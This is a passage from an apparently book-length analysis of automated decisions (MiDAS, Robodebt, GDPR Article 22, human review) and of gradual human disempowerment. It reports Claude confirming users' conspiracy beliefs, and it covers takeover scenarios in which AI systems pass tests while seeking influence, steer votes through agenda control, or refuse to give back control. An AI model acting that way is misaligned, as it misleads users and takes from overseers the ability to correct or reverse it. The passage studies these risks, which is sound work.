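A public agency's mistakes fall on other people, whereas a company that misses its agents' mistakes usually bears the loss itself. In Michigan and Australia, agencies used software to accuse benefit claimants of fraud or demand money back, and hundreds of thousands of people faced claims for debts that the agencies couldn't prove. European law gives people some right to a human decision, but human review helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree with the software. Automation has also brought measurable benefits, such as shorter drives and better cancer screening.

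### Michigan's fraud accusations

In late 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. State officials said it was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

Many of the accusations arose because the agency took a worker's total wages for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, and so to have hidden wages during weeks with no income. The agency had averaged wages in 72% of cases in one group of accusations that it later withdrew, according to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance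 fraud determinations* (2017). Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reported that the system also had trouble importing data, so it often accused people based on incomplete information.

People accused of fraud by MiDAS, Michigan's automated unemployment claims system, had to prove their innocence. According to their complaints, as summarised by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent people a questionnaire and found them guilty if they didn't answer within ten days, though many had stopped claiming benefits and no longer checked their online accounts. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits on top of repayment, so a dispute over $1,000 could lead to a bill for $5,000. The state auditor also found that the agency hadn't given people proper notice of the accusations, which kept them from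 appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The agency later reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). Error rates based on appeals are usually too high, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Here the rate from appeals was about right, since the auditor had found that 92% of appealed accusations were overturned.

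Staff had some part in about 28,000 other cases. The agency overturned 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454 it reviewed. Accusations were therefore wrong about half as often when staff were involved. This comparison is rough because staff may have handled different kinds of cases and the agency was judging its own work.

The agency stopped using a computer alone to decide fraud cases in August 2015, but repaying people took much longer. It agreed to refund $20.8 million in 2017. By then, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, its penalty fund had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, so false accusations had been bringing in money. In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, a judge approved a further $20 million settlement.

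### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services divided benefit recipients' annual income in tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*.

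Robodebt's income averaging would make a student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing during term appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

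Before Robodebt, staff had investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for records. The scheme left that work to recipients. Its debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so people had to find payslips that could be five or six years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress, and how the government passed some debts to private collectors. Members of an appeals tribunal rejected averaging many times, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the scheme continued.

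According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the Australian government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. That is an average of at most about A$4,300 each. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's because in 2020 the government cancelled every debt based on income averaging, including those of people it may have overpaid.

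The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In a preface, she wrote that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy, but was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public (reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). In September 2025, ten years after Robodebt began, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

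Neither system used anything like an AI agent. By the definitions used earlier, their accusations were only machine-executed, since people had chosen both the rule and the response in advance. The cases still matter for agents because the damage came from making accusations take so little effort. Once an agency can demand money with almost no effort, it has little reason to check the demand before sending it, so the recipient has to check it instead.

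An agent could make fewer mistakes than either system, for instance by reading payslips to see which weeks someone had worked. But its mistakes might be harder to undo. Australia could search its records for averaged incomes to find the people it had wronged, and cancel all their debts together. If an agent misread each file in a different way, a government would have no single fault to search for.

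### Choosing contracts to cancel

In 2025, an AI system helped American officials decide which contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers and buys services from thousands of companies. A software engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that gave the start of each contract to a language model and asked whether the department could do without that contract. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them, as ProPublica reported in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025).

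The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often left out what the contractor was supposed to do. It also valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that his code had made mistakes and that nobody should simply follow its output.

He and the department both said that people checked the list before cancelling anything. By June 2025, ProPublica had found about two dozen cancelled contracts from the list, or about 1% of it, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Staff may have rejected most of the model's suggestions or not yet reached them. Either way, this looks more like human review than anything MiDAS had. But the department could still have cancelled the wrong contracts, even if it kept most of them. Staff would also have needed to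 know what a contract was for, and the text given to the model often left that out.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as an automatic refusal of credit. It allows these decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

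An organisation could try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first ruling on Article 22. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but said the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

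The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and a German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore significantly affected the woman, and SCHUFA had made an automated decision even though the bank made the final decision on the loan. Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless one of its exceptions applies.

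The Court was also concerned that if only the bank counted as making a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that lenders may have thought having an employee who usually followed the score kept them outside Article 22, which may no longer be true.

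The ruling didn't set a threshold for how often a score must determine the outcome to count as a decision. A score that leads to refusal 98% of the time presumably counts, but one that does so 60% of the time may not. It is also unclear how the reasoning applies when the same organisation runs the software and employs the reviewer, since there is then no legal gap created by splitting the work between companies. If courts extend the reasoning to AI agents, an agent's recommendation could count as a decision whenever people nearly always accept it.

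In February 2025, the Court also strengthened people's rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, holding that a woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data. A formula alone wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, a court or regulator would have to weigh that claim against her rights.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, lets organisations make most automated decisions without first meeting one of Article 22's exceptions, unless the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and challenge the result, but the Act leaves more of the work to them, because they have to know about the decision and object to it.

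The EU might also loosen the rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change in an early draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among the position's main points. Negotiations on a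 final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

### Does a reviewer change the outcome?

Some human reviewers barely look at the cases they decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a program that flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, a patient's right to have a doctor sign each decision would have changed very little. Cigna disputed the report and said the program sped up payment for routine treatments.

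Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which ones to investigate. A program gives each case a risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what staff did when a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overruling the program required a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's account and could compare the score with it.

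The radiologists in the earlier experiment on automation bias also had independent evidence, the mammogram, but the wrong suggestion still misled most of them. Useful review seems to require independent information, but having that information isn't enough.

AI may help more by directing people's attention than by suggesting an answer. Swedish hospitals tested this in a randomised trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, sent only the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for them to check. Radiologists detected 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 in a control group of almost the same size (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). They did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and false alarms were only slightly more common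 (1.5% of women compared with 1.4%).

The software in that trial allocated a scarce resource, the second radiologist's time, but a person still read every image. Unlike Michigan's claimants, the women didn't have to prove anything. The trial also had a control group, so researchers could measure whether the new arrangement was better. Neither Michigan nor Australia tested its system against caseworkers before using it on everyone.

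### Prices, feeds and routes

Most automated decisions in daily life are too small for anyone to appeal. For example, a shop's software may set a different price for each customer. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra tested this at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charged small employers $99 a month. They quoted new customers random prices from $19 to $399 and used the results to predict how much each kind of customer would pay.

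The best single price would have raised expected profit by 55%, and personal prices would have raised it by another 19%. Compared with the best single price, personal pricing would have left customers as a group worse off, but more than 60% of them better off. The best single price was more than three times the old price of $99, so a customer could gain by this measure and still pay much more than before. Most of the extra profit came from discovering that employers would pay more, which didn't require charging them different prices. These customers were businesses, and grocery shoppers might respond differently.

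Recommendation algorithms choose which posts people see on social networks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other side didn't change significantly.

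Turning the program off had no comparable effect. People on the program's feed had started to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. Letting people opt out of automated choices later may therefore not undo all of the effects. But X in 2023 was an unusual case. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, they spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

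Navigation apps offer a clearer benefit. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), Arora, Cabannes and colleagues simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time. Users who would otherwise have taken a different route saved 19.5%, or about four minutes on a 20-minute trip. These savings are less certain than the screening results because they come from a simulation and most of the team worked at Google. The estimate also leaves out the effects on people who live on quiet streets where the app sends traffic.

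A driver using a navigation app chooses the destination and can ignore the directions, and few people seem to feel they have given anything up. A person who sees a personalized price or a recommended post has less control, because they can't see the alternatives and the company's goal may differ from theirs.

### A web built for machines

Website owners are starting to design for agents as well as people. An agent using an ordinary website has to examine the code or a picture of the screen to work out which button adds an item to the basket. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed a standard called WebMCP that would let a site list its functions for agents. An airline could offer a flight search that takes two cities and a date, and the agent would fill in the values directly. This should be quicker and less error-prone, but it lets the site's owner decide which functions to list.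 If the airline leaves out refunds, a customer's agent may have to search the page for the refund button.

Some companies want to keep other firms' agents off their sites. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its user, and accused it of disguising the browser's agent as a person. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same access as the customer who sends it. Amazon earns money from adverts that an agent might ignore. The dispute is an example of the power over access that Sharp and colleagues described.

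Shops will probably also change how they present products, because a photograph of a sofa in a sunny room may have little effect on an agent that reads only dimensions, prices and delivery dates. Better product data would help people too.

Many publishers give their articles away and earn money when visitors see adverts or subscribe, so they earn nothing when a machine reads a page and passes on the answer. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of those that didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of searches that showed one.

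For every 1,000 searches, that is about 80 visits to websites instead of 150, plus around 10 from links in the summaries. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people who ask a simple question may need only a short answer anyway. These people may be better off, since they get the answer without opening a page full of adverts. The harm would come later, if publishers could no longer afford to write the articles that the summaries draw on.

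### Handing over personal decisions

People also hand decisions to AI in private conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered.

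A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical requests, and a stronger one rated that potential in the rest, from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, a test that isn't very demanding on a four-level scale.

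Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might leave someone with a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude confirmed some users' belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. The other two kinds, handing over moral judgments and handing over personal decisions, were rarer. But the researchers calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind daily.

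The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with roughly 5% of those about healthcare and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and they often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

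A count of actions can also miss the machine's role in such messages. In some conversations, Claude wrote an entire romantic message, including the emojis, and told the user to wait three or four hours before sending it. Because a person then pressed "send", a log would attribute the message to that person, although Claude had chosen both the content and the timing.

The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models but was too gradual for that alone to explain it. Different people may have started to rate conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study covers only one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation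 separately, so it can't show whether a person grows more dependent over months.

Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on advice and regretted it. Training models on such ratings could therefore teach them to encourage dependence. To test this, the researchers had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score replies during training, to pick the best. Choosing from more replies did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

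## Could people lose control permanently without any single failure?

People could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state as machines replace them in many small steps, without a takeover or disaster. It is much less certain that the loss would be permanent. Someone who regrets a message that Claude wrote can write the next one alone, and Michigan stopped letting a computer decide fraud cases by itself. Such corrections need people who can still do the work and institutions that have some reason to listen to them.

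*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey its owner.

### Why do institutions serve people at all?

Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely because these systems can't run without people. A café needs customers with money, and most customers have money because an employer needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century.

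People also steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these efforts matter less than institutions' dependence on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has reason to educate them and can't provoke them too far. Police officers can refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because a movement that destroys its followers runs out of people to spread it.

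AI could weaken all these kinds of dependence at once. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, whereas AI might eventually do the rest too. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. A tax strike by workers would cost it 80% of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies later raise the total to $1,000 billion and wage taxes still bring in $80 billion, the same strike would cost it 8%. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens.

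Competition rewards those who replace people. A firm whose staff examine every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't do this, and it must pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for an AI agent. Governments face similar pressure from each other, especially over weapons. People may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate.

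Institutions can correct one another, as when the state protects workers from the market, but companies can also influence the institutions that might restrain them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. If wages collapsed, the state could still protect people by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People could then keep buying things, but they would depend on the state, and that dependence would no longer be mutual.

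The spending and wage figures show that the economy needs people now, but not that it serves people because it needs them. The rest of the argument relies on that second claim.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

One of the two outcomes Kulveit and colleagues distinguish is relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or grow richer but lose their share of influence. They might live on dividends or a basic income while most of the economy builds computing centres for purposes unrelated to them. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what existing laws mean.

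The comparison for culture is with Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their grandparents had, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries they live in.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. For example, a household might earn $50,000 and spend $15,000 on housing, food and energy. Its income could then double to $100,000 while AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until the same necessities cost $150,000. The household couldn't afford them, although films and medical advice might cost it almost nothing. Competition for land and energy was also the weakest point in Restrepo's argument that workers would earn at least as much as before AI.

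Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because the usual economic statistics would improve, and many people might not object to it. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's living standards fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. That is a value judgment, and a family whose income had just doubled might disagree. But relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment, since people with 1% of the spending power can't outbid whoever controls the other 99% for land.

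### Christiano's proxies and Critch's production web

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow loss of control six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that developers train AI by trial and error, which works for goals people can measure quickly, so AI will get much better at those than at goals people can't measure. For example, a police force can reduce *reported* crime by preventing crime or by discouraging reports, and discouraging reports may be easier for a system trained on the figures.

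People would notice some of these problems and fix the measures. Christiano thinks that this work would eventually become too complicated for people and that they would hand it over as well. Investors would still own shares and sometimes try to use their profits to change the world, but advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Such manipulation is one reason why owners and voters might be satisfied with institutions that had stopped serving them, which *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly leaves unexplained.

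The second half of Christiano's post is more violent. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, and they would pass their tests, since behaving well is a good way to be given more responsibility. During a war or natural disaster, so many automated systems might then fail together that people couldn't recover. Since that is a failure, only the first half describes people losing control without one. Christiano also imagines a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

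The gradual loss of control might not last long. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would probably follow, perhaps about a year after things had gone wrong. He also said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a world that handles AI more competently than he expects but still ends badly, because aligning AI with human intentions turns out to be harder than he expects.

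In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch focuses on markets rather than training. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. In one, the "production web", automated companies supply one another with materials, machines and electricity until they need nothing from anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell on how this could happen. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those close deals faster. Once these companies can meet all their needs by trading with one another, they no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people.

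Korinek's hundred machines, which mined, generated power and built more machines, showed that such an economy could sustain itself. Critch explains why companies might drift into one even if nobody wanted to. He calls the drift a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it depends little on which agents carry out which parts. If one company becomes more considerate and slows down, customers take their orders to a competitor. Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group* quotes him giving wars and economies as the obvious examples of such processes.

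A commenter on Critch's post asked why this would go badly for shareholders. A fully automated company could trade in the web and produce as efficiently as any other while still obeying its shareholders and spending its profits as they wish. If every company were like that, people would still receive the proceeds. The production web scenario must therefore also assume either that owners can't really direct their companies or that the companies together do damage that no owner intends. Critch seems to have the second in mind, at least partly. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. This is his personal estimate, and Christiano was more hopeful.

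### Counting who can still decide

Any single replacement may be sensible, so it is hard to tell from one whether people are losing control. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, proposes a way to track the combined effect. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants, and *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The model tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

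A town committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because three people can be picked from five in ten ways. Moon and Boudreaux name three ways AI can erode human agency, and the table applies each to this committee.

| Committee | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions of people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Two people removed | 2 | 3 | 3 |
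| Two AIs added | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five people, but an AI picks the options | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Removing people is called "human disenfranchisement". For example, if software does the work of two members and the town abolishes their seats, two people can make decisions that used to require three.

"AI enfranchisement" means adding AIs to the group that decides. If two AIs join five people who decide by majority vote, three people who agree can no longer win by themselves, because a majority is now four of seven votes. If both AIs run on the same model and always vote alike, they can win with the support of any two people, and outvoting them takes four of the five.

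With agenda control, the AI has no vote but chooses what the members vote on. Suppose the town can afford only one of a park, a library or a pool. Two members prefer the park, then the library, then the pool. Two others prefer the library, then the pool, then the park. The fifth prefers the pool, then the park, then the library. In a vote between two options, the park beats the library by 3 to 2, the library beats the pool by 4 to 1, and the pool beats the park by 3 to 2. The AI can therefore get any of the three built by choosing which two the committee votes on. Preferences don't often form a circle like this. If one option would beat each of the others, the AI could stop it from winning only by leaving it out.

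The table's last row is the same as its first, even though the AI may have decided the outcome. To detect the change, someone would have to ask which members could get the park chosen from *all* the possible options, which requires knowing what options the AI left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms for this reason.

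The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system, but it could also be a human dictator or all twelve members of a jury that must be unanimous. We can therefore infer little from the number of coalitions without knowing who is in them.

Moon and Boudreaux give a way to measure the erosion of human agency, but not evidence that it is happening, which would be difficult to collect. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. A falling override rate is as ambiguous as the 93% approval rate for agents' requests, because people may be paying less attention or the recommendations may have improved.

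### Why couldn't people take control back?

Boudreaux gives several reasons why the end state could be permanent. People might no longer have the skills to take over and would depend on AI, and removing it from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The AIs would also have to agree to give power back.

Skills can disappear without anyone deciding to lose them. A tax office with 1,000 assessors, 40 of whom retire each year, might start using AI agents and stop hiring. If it resumed hiring after ten years, it would still have 600 assessors who could train new ones, but after 25 years it would have none.

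*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a related loss. In the model, good decisions require general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. A gardener who works out why the tomatoes are dying learns something that may help the neighbours, while one who follows an agent's instructions saves the tomatoes but learns little. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but when agents are very accurate, the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit. The model also has a tipping point in the amount of knowledge a community shares. The paper is theoretical and has not been peer-reviewed, so it shows how knowledge could collapse rather than how likely that is.

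Lost skills would probably delay people more than stop them. The tax office could train new staff using manuals, retired employees or the agents themselves, and might have a working department again in five years. The delay would matter most in an emergency.

Dependence on machines is harder to undo if rivals remain dependent. Christiano expected some countries to "really put on the brakes" but then fall behind economically and militarily. So even a government that could retrain its assessors might be afraid to switch off the agents that design its weapons.

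By then the agents might also be able to refuse to give back control. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, people would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from reversing the change. In his account, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose the reversal.

Refusal is the only one of these reasons that could make the loss permanent by itself. It also fits least well with *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument is meant to hold even if every AI does what its owner asks. Obedient agents could still block a reversal if they obeyed someone other than the people seeking it. A ministry's agents might turn down a request from citizens because only the ministry may change the rules, and the ministry might have no reason to change them. The loss would then last as long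 as citizens could not pressure the ministry.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard, counting disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't meet that standard, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done and institutions that can revise the arrangement. That standard seems right. Most of the evidence so far, such as the growing share of code that Claude writes, shows that people are handing over work but has almost no bearing on whether they could take it back.

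### Would votes, property and regulation protect people?

Citizens of a democracy could vote out a government that let AI harm them, even if the government no longer needed their taxes. Norway found oil more than fifty years ago and is still a democracy, so a government that can rely on other income won't necessarily turn against its citizens. Retired people no longer supply labour, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions.

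Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police and army, and that pensioners have working relatives. They expect elections to continue but to matter less. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that voters can remove a president who takes too many risks, while the systems that make decisions for them may face less democratic oversight. It may also be unclear what those systems did or why. Voters could still remove the politicians who chose the systems, but this would help only if voters found out what had gone wrong and the replacements could control the systems better.

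This dispute depends on whether institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway's example suggests that they can, at least while people still staff the state, but no country has tried running a state without human staff.

If people own the AI companies, they can keep the income and in principle give the orders. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that AIs would run but identifiable people would have to own. But *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology is changing fast. English landowners had most of the wealth before the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

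The landowners are a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment. Many of their families stayed rich for generations, and courts kept enforcing their titles. For property to fail completely, either courts would have to stop enforcing it or owners, like Christiano's investors, would have to become unable to tell whether anyone was following their instructions. The second seems more likely to happen gradually, because nobody has to break a law.

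Governments can also limit what AI may do. Kulveit and colleagues favour some such limits but regard them mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule denies companies, the more reason they have to get around it. Countries that adopt limits may also lose ground to those that don't. Competition doesn't always prevent countries from acting first, though. Britain restricted child labour in its textile mills in 1833, before its main competitors did, and its industry kept growing. A ban on AI in some line of work might cost a country far more than that, and whether the ban could last would depend largely on how much more.

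### Would an honest agent raise the alarm?

Agents that really serve their users should warn them if they are losing control. A shareholder could ask her agent whether the company still does what she wants, and a citizen could ask his which party would protect his influence. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, made a version of this argument in the comments under Christiano's post. He thought it would be unstable to have a long middle period in which AI was good enough to avoid disasters but slowly led society astray. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and repair most of the damage, unless they had already lost the power to do so, in which case they would soon lose nearly everything else.

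Shulman was responding to Christiano, who had said that AI might be safe enough to avoid obvious disasters, such as killing people, and still fail in ways too complicated for people to understand. They disagree about whether an AI can be good enough to prevent visible harm but not good enough to help find hidden harm. If Shulman is right, a slow, unnoticed loss of control is less likely, but a fast one would be just as dangerous. He also thought the loss might not be global. He could imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's remained under human control.

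Honest warnings may also fail because one person may be unable to act on them. Suppose a town has 100 shops. Each owner who replaces the staff with agents saves $50,000 a year, but the former staff then have less to spend, which costs every shop in town $1,000 in profit. An owner who does this alone comes out $49,000 ahead. If all 100 do it, each saves $50,000 but loses $100,000. An honest agent could explain this to its owner, who would still be better off replacing the staff whatever the others did. The warning would help only if the owners could agree to hold back together, perhaps with their agents negotiating for them. So the important premise in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people will fail to coordinate, which could be true even if every agent were perfectly honest.

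Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that AI agents would be a threat even if they always acted in people's interests. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian make decisions for someone who can't make them. If AI chose better than people did, anyone who insisted on choosing for themselves would be worse off, and people would gradually forget how to choose. Krook holds that no benefit can make up for losing one's autonomy, but someone could accept all his predictions and still disagree because they care less about making their own choices. His comparison also leaves out that a person under a conservatorship can't end it by deciding to, whereas someone who takes an agent's advice can ignore it the next day, unless one of the obstacles to taking back control has become real.

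People have often reversed delegation, sometimes after decades. Australia cancelled the robodebts within five years. Paris took its water supply back from private companies in 2010, after about 25 years. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have many chances to notice a bad arrangement and end it.

But both reversals had help that might be missing here. Australians knew something was wrong because they received bills for money they didn't owe, while people whose incomes were rising might have no complaint. Paris could take on workers who already knew how to run the pipes and pumps, but a city that had left that job to agents for 25 years would have to rely on the agents for that knowledge.

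## Which measures could keep people in control of allocation?

People can already limit what a single agent spends, and companies are developing shared standards for doing it securely. Measures that would change who owns the machines, or who gets scarce computing power, are mostly proposals. Trading halts, selective review and the right to a human decision help once a system is acting, but they don't settle how much authority an agent should have.

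### Spending limits

An agent that has its owner's card number can buy anything the card will pay for. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, instead gives the agent a mandate, a digitally signed permission that other companies can check. According to the protocol's overview, existing payment systems assume that a person clicked the button to pay. When an agent pays, it can be unclear whether it had permission and who is liable if it didn't.

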